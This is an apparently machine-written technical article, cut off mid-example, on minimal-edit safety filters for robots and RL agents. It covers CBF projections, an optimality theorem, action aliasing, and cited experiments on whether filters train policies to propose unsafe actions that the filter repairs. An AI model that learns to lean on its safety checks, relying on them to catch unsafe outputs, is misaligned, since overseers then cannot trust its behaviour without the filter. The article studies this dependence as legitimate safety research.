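# Minimal-edit safety filters for AI agents and whether they push policies toward the boundary

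## How a minimal-edit filter changes an action

A safety filter checks each action an automated agent proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. A minimal-edit filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action, by some measure of distance. Control engineers developed such filters for robots, cars and aircraft, and most of the evidence about them still comes from those uses. More recently, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) bases guardrails for generative AI agents on the design of a safety filter, and Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe the minimal-edit version as a check on the commands that a language model issues to a physical system.

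Researchers disagree about how a minimal-edit filter affects the agent whose actions it corrects. A small correction might leave the agent's task mostly intact. It might also teach an agent that trains with the filter in place to keep proposing unsafe actions, because the filter always repairs them, and to operate at the edge of what the filter permits. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of how the filter works.

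### Policies, safe sets and safe actions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from its current state (for a robot, typically its position and velocity). In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at each step, which is a number set by the designer that need not reflect safety. An algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the return, which is the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

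When a filter is present, the proposed action is what the policy outputs, and the executed action is what the system carries out after filtering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), who trained controllers for a small quadrotor drone, call these the uncertified and certified actions in *Safety Filtering While Training*. The two are the same when the proposed action is safe.

The filter must also account for whether the system can stay safe later. A car half a metre from a wall at high speed has not crashed yet, but braking can't stop it in time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore define a safe set as a set of permitted states that the system can stay within indefinitely, given the right controls. Their running example is a small vehicle on a race track. The faster it goes, the further its safe set shrinks inward from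 the edges of the track, because it needs more room to stop or turn. The edge of the safe set is the boundary. The safe action set is the set of actions that the filter accepts in a given state.

A filter that changes as few actions as possible does not necessarily make the smallest possible change to each one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that always keeps the system inside the largest possible safe set and changes an action only when that action would leave this set. The definition does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so a filter could satisfy it by choosing the safe action closest to the proposal or the one farthest from it. Many practical filters make the smallest edit that reaches their set of safe actions, but that set is smaller than it needs to be, so they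 can also change actions that were already safe.

### The closest safe action

Write u for the proposed action and v for the executed one, both as lists of numbers (speeds, torques, steering angles). The filter solves

minimise ‖v − u‖² over v, subject to the safety constraint on v.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies this form. It assumes that the safe action set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, so there is only one closest action.

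With a single linear constraint, aᵀv ≤ b, the answer takes a few lines. Here a is a list of numbers as long as the action, b is one number, and both may change with the state. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, then v = u, at distance zero. If it does not, the answer has to lie exactly on the plane aᵀv = b, because from any point strictly inside one could slide a little toward u and shorten the distance without breaking the constraint. The shortest path from u to a plane runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of a. So v = u − λa for some positive number λ. Substituting this into aᵀv = b gives aᵀu − λ‖a‖² = b, hence λ = (aᵀu − b)/‖a‖². One formula covers both cases:

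v = u − [max(0, aᵀu − b) / ‖a‖²] a

In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) derive the same expression for the torques of a robot arm, so the robot does not need to run an optimiser at every step.

The term aᵀu − b is the amount by which the proposed action violates the constraint. The filter removes only that excess, so every edited action lies on the boundary of the safe action set.

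Suppose two motors share a power limit, v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1, and the policy proposes (1, 0.4). The excess is 0.4 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the filter takes 0.2 off each motor and executes (0.8, 0.2), the closest safe action. Executing (0.6, 0.4) or (1, 0), which each reduce only one motor, would be just as safe, but those actions are 0.4 from the proposal, compared with 0.28 for the filter's choice. Whether (0.8, 0.2) best serves the task depends on what the motors are for, which the formula does not include.

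In practice, actuators have limits, and designers may want a change to one actuator to count for more than the same change to another. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) treats both cases. When each actuator has limits, the filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem instead of using the one-line formula. There may also be no safe action. If a is zero, the action has no influence on the constraint, so every action passes if b is at least zero and none passes otherwise. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that the projection is undefined when no action is safe. Their own filter, which they tested on a humanoid robot, then moves toward the action with the least predicted harm.

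### Where the constraint comes from

The constraint has to encode the look-ahead, and the most common device for this is a control barrier function, or CBF. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) set these functions out as the safety counterpart of the older mathematics of stability. A CBF is a smooth function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter accepts an action only if it satisfies

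ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h shrinks, and at the boundary it is zero. For h to count as a CBF, every state in the safe set must offer at least one available action that meets the condition. Wang and colleagues give the resulting guarantee: under mild technical conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality throughout the safe set never leaves it.

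For a large class of machines, the motion depends linearly on the action, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, even if it depends on the state x in a complicated way. The condition is then also linear in u and takes the form aᵀu ≤ b given above, with a = −g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + α(h(x)), where ∇h is the gradient of h. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, so engineers call a filter that does this at each step a CBF-QP. If the actuators have no limits, the projection formula gives the solution directly, and the edit pushes the action in the direction that raises h fastest.

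The function α controls how early and how gently the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the linear choice of α for a discrete-time system, where h may lose at most a fraction s of its value per step. With s = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next step would leave the safe set. As s falls toward zero, it intervenes earlier and more gently.

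Finding a valid h is the hard part. Wang and colleagues say that no universal method exists, and that different valid choices give different safe sets, often smaller than the largest possible one. A CBF-QP is therefore a minimal-edit filter, but usually not a perfect one.

### Overriding with a fallback policy

The main alternative to choosing the closest safe action is to hand control to a fallback policy trained or designed only for safety. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the task policy runs unchanged until the system reaches the boundary, and then the fallback takes the action that steers away from failure as strongly as possible. This method interferes as rarely as any filter can, but when it does, it ignores the proposed action completely. If the task policy keeps driving back toward the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the two policies, which is called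 chattering.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) abandons the hard switch to a safe policy because that policy disregarded the task and the switching made the robot jitter. Its filter instead samples up to 200 candidate actions, discards those that a learned safety score rejects, and executes the remaining one closest to the proposed action. If none passes, it executes the average action of the safety-trained policy.

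Aircraft designers face the same choice. Older systems take the controls away from the pilot and fly a preset escape manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted blend of the pilot's command and a backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16, with the weight on the backup growing as the aircraft nears a limit. Their filter kept the aircraft within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, including ones in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. They say the aim is to let the aircraft operate on the edge of its safe envelope without crossing it, so closeness to the boundary is a large part of the filter's purpose.

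### A robot and a wall

A robot stands 3 m from a wall, and its policy always proposes moving toward the wall at 1 m/s. Let h be the remaining distance d, so that the safe set is every position on the near side of the wall and its boundary is contact with the wall. If the robot moves at speed v, then ḣ = −v. With α(h) = h (a gain of 1 per second), the CBF condition becomes v ≤ d, where v is in metres per second and d is in metres. The projection formula then reduces to v = min(1, d).

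For the first two seconds the filter edits nothing, because the robot is at least 1 m away. From then on the permitted speed equals the distance, and the distance shrinks as e^−(t−2).

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Proposed speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) | Edit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
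| 4 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After five seconds the robot is about 5 cm from the wall and still moving slowly forward. It never touches the wall, and every executed action is safe. By then the filter is cancelling 95% of what the policy proposes.

Changing α changes how the robot approaches the boundary, but the distance still goes to zero in the end. At α = 0.5 per second, the filter starts to brake at 2 m, and after five seconds the robot is still 27 cm away. At α = 4, it starts to brake at 25 cm, and after five seconds the gap is a few hundredths of a millimetre. Wang and colleagues show that enforcing the CBF condition limits how fast h can shrink. Once the filter is active, h shrinks at exactly that limit for this robot, because the closest safe action to a requested speed that is too high is the fastest speed allowed.

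Even a perfect filter would let this robot run at full speed until the third second, because the robot can stop instantly and the largest safe set therefore reaches all the way to the wall. If the fallback policy backed away from the wall, the robot would retreat a little, resume its approach, and chatter. Keeping it at a distance requires an addition such as a mandatory margin or a fallback that retreats early. The problem can also occur without a wall. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filtered system can come to rest at points where the original controller would have kept moving, and that all such points lie on the boundary.

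Something similar happens with a far more complicated policy. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm carrying a conductive object past the two terminals of a battery, and counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 mm of both. The policy was a large vision-language-action model, which they kept frozen. Without a filter, 26.9% of episodes contained a hazard. They tested two filters that used the same rule against being close to both terminals at once. A fallback that moved the object away cut the hazard rate to 1.6%, while an approximate closest-action correction cut it to 14.1%. Task success was 42.7% with the fallback and 46.9% with the correction, a difference that was not statistically significant.

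Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the correction holding the object near the edge of the forbidden region. A further test supports this explanation. When they let a correction use up 90% of the remaining clearance at once instead of 50%, under a slightly different rule, hazards rose from 10.9% to 17.7%. However, their correction was only a local approximation, and on 9% of interventions it found no acceptable direction and held the arm still. Some of the remaining hazard may come from these limitations rather than from closeness to the edge.

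### Two things "pushed toward the boundary" can mean

The wall robot ends at the boundary even though it learns nothing and its policy never changes. A report that a filter "pushes the agent toward the boundary" could therefore mean either that the agent ended up there under a fixed policy, or that learning moved the policy itself toward the boundary.

Pushing a policy toward the boundary can mean two things. The first is that the system spends its time close to the edge of the safe set when it acts. The second is that the policy proposes actions outside the safe action set, so the filter has to keep editing them. The wall robot does both after the first second, so it illustrates the two effects well but doesn't help much in telling them apart.

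How close a system gets to the boundary doesn't show whether its policy proposes unsafe actions. Suppose a second robot's policy proposes min(1, d), so it slows down by itself as it nears the wall. Behind the same filter, it follows exactly the same path as the first robot, but the filter never edits its actions. Someone watching only the motion could not tell the two robots apart. Without the filter, the first robot hits the wall at full speed after three seconds, while the second keeps creeping toward it. Unsafe proposals also don't have to bring a system close to the boundary. The F-16 pilot who tried to break the limits made unsafe proposals on purpose, and a filter with a generous margin could have corrected every one of them while keeping the aircraft far from any limit.

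The measurement therefore has to match the claim. The system's distance from the boundary doesn't show whether the policy's proposed actions are safe, and the number of filter interventions gives little indication of how close the system came to the boundary. Neither shows that the filter taught the policy anything. To show that, one would want to train the same policy with and without the filter and find that its proposals change differently.

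### Where the filter sits during learning

Whether the filter can affect what the policy learns depends on when engineers add it. In the simplest set-up, used for Cao and colleagues' robot arm, they add it only at deployment. The policy has finished learning, or somebody wrote it by hand, and it cannot adapt. The filter can still keep the system moving close to the boundary, but it cannot have caused the policy's unsafe proposals. The usual complaint about this set-up is poor performance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a controller designed without regard to the filter may repeatedly propose actions that violate the constraints. The filter blocks each one, so the system oscillates and wastes effort.

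A second arrangement puts the filter in the training environment. The policy proposes u, the filter executes v, and the learning algorithm records u with the next state and reward that v produced. The algorithm therefore treats the filter's corrections as part of the environment's dynamics. Half a metre from a wall, for example, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 m/s all execute as 0.5 m/s and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, because many unsafe proposals lead to one executed action and the learner cannot distinguish them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms able to learn from another policy's data may store v instead of u, treating the filter as an expert to imitate.

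The filter can also be part of the policy. The projection becomes the last layer of the neural network, and the algorithm treats v as the policy's own action. The algorithm differentiates through the projection when updating the network, so the update directly accounts for how the executed action changes with the proposed one. The layers before the projection still compute a raw proposal, which may be unsafe.

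Oh and colleagues argue that filtering keeps the task intact because a policy trained and run with a perfect filter can perform as well as the best safe policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend training with the filter on but warn that the agent may come to rely on it and perform badly without it. Lin and Xu (2026) argue in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that closeness, at least as engineers usually measure it, is the wrong aim because choosing the nearest safe action does not account for long-term performance.

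## The case that filtering keeps the task intact

Oh and colleagues argue that safety filters need not reduce performance, contrary to the common complaint that an agent learns its task less well when a filter keeps overriding it. If a filter blocks only the actions that no safe policy could use, every safe way of doing the task is still available, and an agent that trains with the filter in place can find the best one. They prove a theorem to this effect, and several robot experiments support it.

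### The task with and without a filter

The theorem uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In state s, the agent takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Oh and colleagues add a failure set, which contains the states that must never occur, such as collisions. In the resulting safety-critical decision process, a policy is safe only if its probability of ever reaching a failure state is zero. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser rule, which limits the agent's expected total safety cost. Because that limit applies to an average, an agent can meet it and still crash occasionally.

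Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In a state s of Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to next is also in Ω*. Call the set of these actions A(s). A policy is safe if it only chooses actions from A(s), and V*(s) is the highest expected return that a safe policy can achieve from s.

The filtered process puts a filter φ between the agent and this environment. The agent may propose any action a, the environment executes φ(s, a), and both the reward and the next state depend on the executed action. In this notation, a perfect filter meets two conditions in every state s of Ω*:

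- φ(s, a) is in A(s), whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules do not change over time. It has three parts. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, however bad its proposals are, because each executed action keeps it inside for one more step. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. (The algorithm's other requirements, such as enough exploration, must still hold.)

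The third part supports the claim about performance. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there, then running that policy through the same filter in the original process is safe and gives a return within ε of V*(s).

The proof of this part has four steps. Suppose a robot's safe speeds in some state run from 0 to 0.5 m/s.

1. Consider every action that could be executed in that state as the proposal varies. The first condition keeps unsafe actions out of this collection. The second puts every safe action into it, because the agent can have any safe action executed by proposing it. The collection is therefore exactly A(s). Proposing 3 m/s adds nothing, since the filter turns it into a speed the robot could have proposed directly.

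2. The best achievable value in a state is the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. In the filtered process the agent chooses among all proposals:

   V(s) = sup over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

   In the original process, a safe policy chooses only among safe actions:

   V(s) = sup over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here sup means the highest value the choices can reach or approach, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. By the first step, both equations take the sup over the same executed actions, so they are the same equation.

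3. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution. The best return in the filtered process is therefore V*(s), the best return of any safe policy.

4. Now take the learned policy, pass each of its proposals through φ, and call the result the executed policy. In the original process it produces the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the learned policy produced in the filtered process. Its return is therefore the same, which puts it within ε of V*(s), and it is safe because every action it takes is in A(s).

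Zhang and colleagues note that exact projection onto the truly safe actions is a perfect filter, so the theorem covers such minimal-edit filters. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value with closest-point projection is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy.

Most practical filters accept fewer actions than a perfect one. The four steps still work for such a filter if its own safe action set replaces A(s), but they show only that the agent can do as well as the best policy limited to the actions this filter accepts. That policy's value may be much lower than V*(s).

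### Training a simulated car behind a filter

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. They ran every method with five random seeds.

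Both filters used a learned fallback policy to override unsafe proposals, but they assessed proposals differently. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of safety. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the proposal if the car could stop safely. This check is more reliable because a stationary car stays safe in these tasks.

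Each filter was applied to a task policy that learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. The two baselines were SAC without a filter, where an episode ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected safety cost.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, because its safety estimate was only approximate, but fewer than either baseline. The filtered policies matched or beat the baselines' returns in both tasks. In the Circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the policy from wasting training on crashes, since driving fast along the circle brings the car close to the wall.

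Filtering did no visible harm in these two fairly simple tasks, but the results don't establish that the policies reached the best safe return, because nobody knows what that return is.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on a problem whose best safe return is known. The agent controls the acceleration of a point on a line, must keep the point between −1 and 1, and earns more the closer the point gets to −2 or 2. The best safe controller has a return of −219.37. A policy trained behind a filter built from an exact CBF scored −219.40, and one trained behind their learned filter scored −220.64. Both scores are close to what the theorem predicts, though the problem is very small.

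The same test applies to the complaint that filters push agents toward the boundary. The reward here is highest outside the safe set, so the best safe controller also brakes close to the boundary. A policy that ends up there is doing the task as well as safety allows, and its position is not evidence that the filter has distorted its behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues got a return of 19.20 in a version of the Circle task when they trained the task policy with the filter in place, but only 8.96 when they added the filter after training. On a simulated humanoid robot that walked near protected areas, the full method kept 97% of an unfiltered policy's return and raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4% to 99.95%.

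### Two robots in a touchdown game

A filter might be a bigger handicap when an opponent can exploit it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a safety filter against a simulated adversary, then trains the task policies with that filter in place and keeps the same filter at deployment.

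Wu and colleagues extend the theorem from a single agent to two-player games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. They prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game, run through the same perfect filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. This holds because a player who could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy could also gain in the filtered game by proposing that policy's actions, which the filter would leave unchanged. The pair would then not be an equilibrium of the filtered game.

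The theorem covers only safe policies, so it does not rule out that a reckless opponent could do better. The experiments included such opponents. Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that handle safety during training: ending the episode at a violation, subtracting a penalty from the reward, CPO, and a penalty whose size adapts during training. They also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added only at deployment. All nine methods played each other, with five training seeds each, in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

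| Method | Wins, symmetric (%) | Safe games, symmetric (%) | Wins, attack–defence (%) | Safe games, attack–defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| … with late filter | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| … with late filter | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
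| … with late filter | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| … with late filter | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter at deployment raised the baselines' safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed no win rate by more than 7.4 points. In the attack–defence game, adding it at deployment lowered three of the four win rates, early termination's by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so it intervened often and disrupted their play.

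S2C was also hard to exploit. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent it faced had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods. On real hardware against a human opponent, S2C completed its task in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. Early termination, the best unfiltered baseline, completed its task in 5 and 6, a small difference for so few trials.

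The simulated results are good evidence that a policy should train with the filter it will use, but they do not directly test the theorem. The filter was imperfect, since one S2C game in ten still contained a violation. Each baseline also handled safety during training in its own way, so the baselines differed from S2C in more than the timing of the filter. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect because they removed only the training through the filter, and their results also favor training with it.

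### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to executed actions and does not restrict proposed ones. The two robots described earlier approach a wall behind the same filter, one always proposing full speed and the other slowing down by itself. They move identically, so they earn the same return, and if one is optimal, so is the other. An optimal policy may therefore propose unsafe actions all the time, and because of action aliasing, its reward gives it no incentive to stop.

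Wu and colleagues say that policies trained with S2C learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. That may be true, but neither theorem implies it, and win rates and safe rates can't confirm it because they don't measure how often the filter intervened.

The guarantee also applies only to a policy together with the filter it trained with. Without the filter, the unsafe proposals would be carried out. Replacing one perfect filter with another can also break the guarantee. Suppose a robot has learned to propose 3 m/s because its filter always turns this into 0.5 m/s, the best safe speed. If engineers install a different perfect filter that responds to unsafe proposals by making the robot back away, the robot will no longer move at the best speed. An agent trained from scratch with either filter could reach the same best return, but this policy is optimal only with the first.

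The theorem lets a perfect filter use any safe replacement, not just the closest one. If a filter replaced every unsafe speed with a full stop, an agent could still earn V*(s) by learning to propose 0.5 m/s directly. The experiments are consistent with this, since two different kinds of filter did well. The filters in Safety Gymnasium overrode unsafe proposals with a fallback policy, while S2C's filter searched for a safe action close to the proposal and used the fallback only if it found none. The theorem therefore supports filtering in general, but gives no reason to prefer a minimal edit to any other safe replacement.

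The choice of replacement matters more when the policy is fixed, because a policy that is still learning can avoid a bad replacement by proposing something safe. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed controller drove the robot forward while a trained adversary pushed it with forces of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, 38% with a last-moment fallback override, and 100% with a filter that chose the closest action meeting its safety condition. The closest-action filter also made smaller edits and let the robot walk steadily forward, while the override caused chattering that often kept it from making progress.

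Closeness may not fully explain this result. The closest-action filter also limited how fast the estimated safety margin could shrink, so it intervened earlier and could block actions that a perfect filter would pass. The override acted only at the last moment, when an error in the learned safety estimate does the most damage. In the battery simulation by Cao and colleagues, which also used a fixed policy, the fallback left far fewer hazards than the closest-action correction did. The two studies don't show that either kind of replacement is safer in general.

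### Why the same return is not the same intent

"Keeping the task intact" can mean that the agent still earns as much reward with the filter as a safe agent can, which is what the theorem guarantees. It can also mean that the agent still does what it was trying to do. The first doesn't imply the second, because different behaviours can earn the same return, and the best safe policy may be very different from the policy the agent would have followed without a filter.

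Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park at any of four goals. Its policy produced four candidate manoeuvres, one per goal, and weighted them by preference. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the side of the car park that the policy initially preferred. One filter looked for the safe path closest to the top-weighted manoeuvre. With this filter, the car never crashed, but it never reached a goal either, and in the illustrated episode it stopped near the wall. Jun and Joa's own filter looked for a safe path that was likely under all four manoeuvres combined. When this filter planned two seconds ahead, the car reached a goal in all 50 scenarios. In the illustrated episode, it turned to the other side and parked there.

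Jun and Joa counted reaching any of the four goals as a success, and by that measure their filter is clearly better. It is less clear which filter did what the passenger wanted. The second filter did the right thing if the passenger just wanted to park, but if the passenger wanted a particular space on the right, it parked the car in the wrong place, and stopping might have been better. The reward in this experiment can't distinguish these cases because it does not record why the policy preferred one side.

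One might hope to get both kinds of preservation from closeness, on the grounds that a policy whose actions barely change should also earn about the same return. Jun and Joa prove a bound of this sort. It compares the filtered policy with the original unfiltered one, which is a more demanding comparison than the best safe policy:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − [√2 γ M / (1 − γ)²] √δ

Here J is the expected return, and M is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour. δ limits how far the filter may shift the policy's distribution over actions in any state, expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

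The bound is very loose for tasks that last more than a few steps. With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require a δ of about 0.0000005. Small edits may well preserve return in practice, but this result provides little evidence that they do.

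The clearest evidence that filters with similar returns can differ in how well they preserve intent comes from a study of people. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 participants drove in a realistic racing simulator with a closest-action filter, a last-moment override, or no filter. Lap times, the natural measure of return in a race, did not differ significantly between the three groups. But drivers with the closest-action filter felt significantly more in control than those with the override, and about as much in control as those with no filter.

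The closest-action filter intervened more often than the override, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but its edits were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on controls that ran from −1 to 1. Oh and colleagues define agency broadly as the degree of control the driver has over the vehicle. Following earlier research in psychology and robotics, they interpret it as the match between intended and actual actions, so they judge it by how much a filter intervenes rather than whether it intervenes. The drivers' reports therefore support minimal edits in a way that the theorem does not, since the theorem applies equally to both filters if they are perfect.

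This finding is harder to apply to trained policies. A driver has intentions before the filter acts and can say afterwards whether the car followed them. For a policy that learned behind a filter, its proposals are the obvious evidence of what it was trying to do. When a proposal is unsafe, a small edit means only that the executed action was close to it. The proposal may be one of many that would have earned the same reward.

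## The case that filtering rewards unsafe proposals

A filter that repairs every unsafe action also keeps the learner from finding out what the consequences of that action would have been. Critics of training with a filter argue from this that the reward gives a policy no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions or, in a stronger version, that the reward favours such proposals. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues is compatible with both versions. The milder one follows from the geometry of replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The stronger one also requires other conditions, typically a task whose best action lies near or beyond the safety limit and a policy that explores at random.

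### Many proposals, one executed action

For the two motors with a shared power limit, the filter turns (1, 0.4), (1.3, 0.7) and (5.8, 5.2) all into (0.8, 0.2), because for each proposal it subtracts equal amounts from the two motors. This is called action aliasing, and Markgraf and colleagues work out exactly which proposals it merges.

Let b be a point on the boundary of a convex safe action set. The normal cone at b is the set of directions n that satisfy

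nᵀ(v − b) ≤ 0 for every safe action v.

The directions that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from b to every safe action form a cone. The filter executes b for every unsafe proposal b + n, where n lies in this cone. The cone is a single ray where the boundary is flat, as it is for the motors, and a wedge at a corner. If each motor had its own limit of 1 instead of a shared one, the filter would replace every proposal above both limits, such as (1.2, 3) or (7, 1.1), with (1, 1).

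Aliasing matters because of the way many of these algorithms learn. They train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. In the simplest case, the actor shifts its action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. If all actions along a ray have the same return, there is no such direction along that ray.

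### A flat critic and a blocked gradient

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of raw proposals. The correct value of b + n then equals the value of b, however far outside the boundary the proposal lies. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. The actor can still learn to move along the boundary, but the critic provides no signal to move its proposals back inside.

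They illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, where the best action was safe. They trained a critic on random actions, then trained a policy for 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action, and the filtered version of that action was still not the best safe one.

When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic only has to value safe actions, so it does not go flat. The damage occurs one step earlier, in the calculation that tells the network how to change its raw proposal. By the chain rule, this calculation multiplies the critic's slope by the Jacobian of the filter, the matrix that describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. For a single linear constraint, differentiating the projection formula gives

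∂v/∂u = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

whenever the filter is editing, where I is the identity matrix. For the two motors, this matrix has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. If the policy raises both motors by 0.1, the executed action does not change at all. If it raises one by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the whole change gets through. The matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it wipes out at least one direction, and the direction it wipes out is the one that leads straight back to the safe set. At a corner it wipes out more. With separate limits on the motors and both proposals too high, nothing gets through.

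Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, identified this as a general problem with projection layers. In their simplest example, a single action must not be negative, so the filter is max(0, u), whose slope is zero for every negative proposal u. They also measured the effect in a simulated bike-sharing system, where a policy distributed 150 bikes among five stations. The gradient at the executed actions was never zero, but it was mostly close to zero after passing back through the projection layer, and the policy learned almost nothing.

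The blocked gradient follows from the mathematics of projection, so it affects every edit. The flat critic is less certain because it depends on the critic being accurate. A critic that has learned the values imperfectly may still slope outside the safe action set, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that this can help. But the help is unreliable, since nothing guarantees that a slope caused by error leads toward safety.

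In practice, a critic can become flat enough to halt learning. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a CBF-QP in the environment. Four of ten runs never learned the task and ended with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range onto a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the stalls to aliasing that covers much of the action range early in training. Aliasing does not always do this much harm, since six runs learned well under the same conditions.

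### From indifference to outward pressure

An example with one action, limited to u ≤ 1, is enough to distinguish the two versions of the critics' argument. The filter clips any proposal above 1 to 1. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this kind of clipping as part of the environment, and so does this example. Its numbers follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

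Suppose first that executing v earns −(v − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5, well within the limit. Proposals of 2 and 3 both execute as 1 and earn −0.25, so a policy that always proposes 2 gains nothing by moving to 3. Proposing 0.5 would earn 0, more than any unsafe proposal, but the policy can't learn this from small changes around 2, because those also execute as 1.

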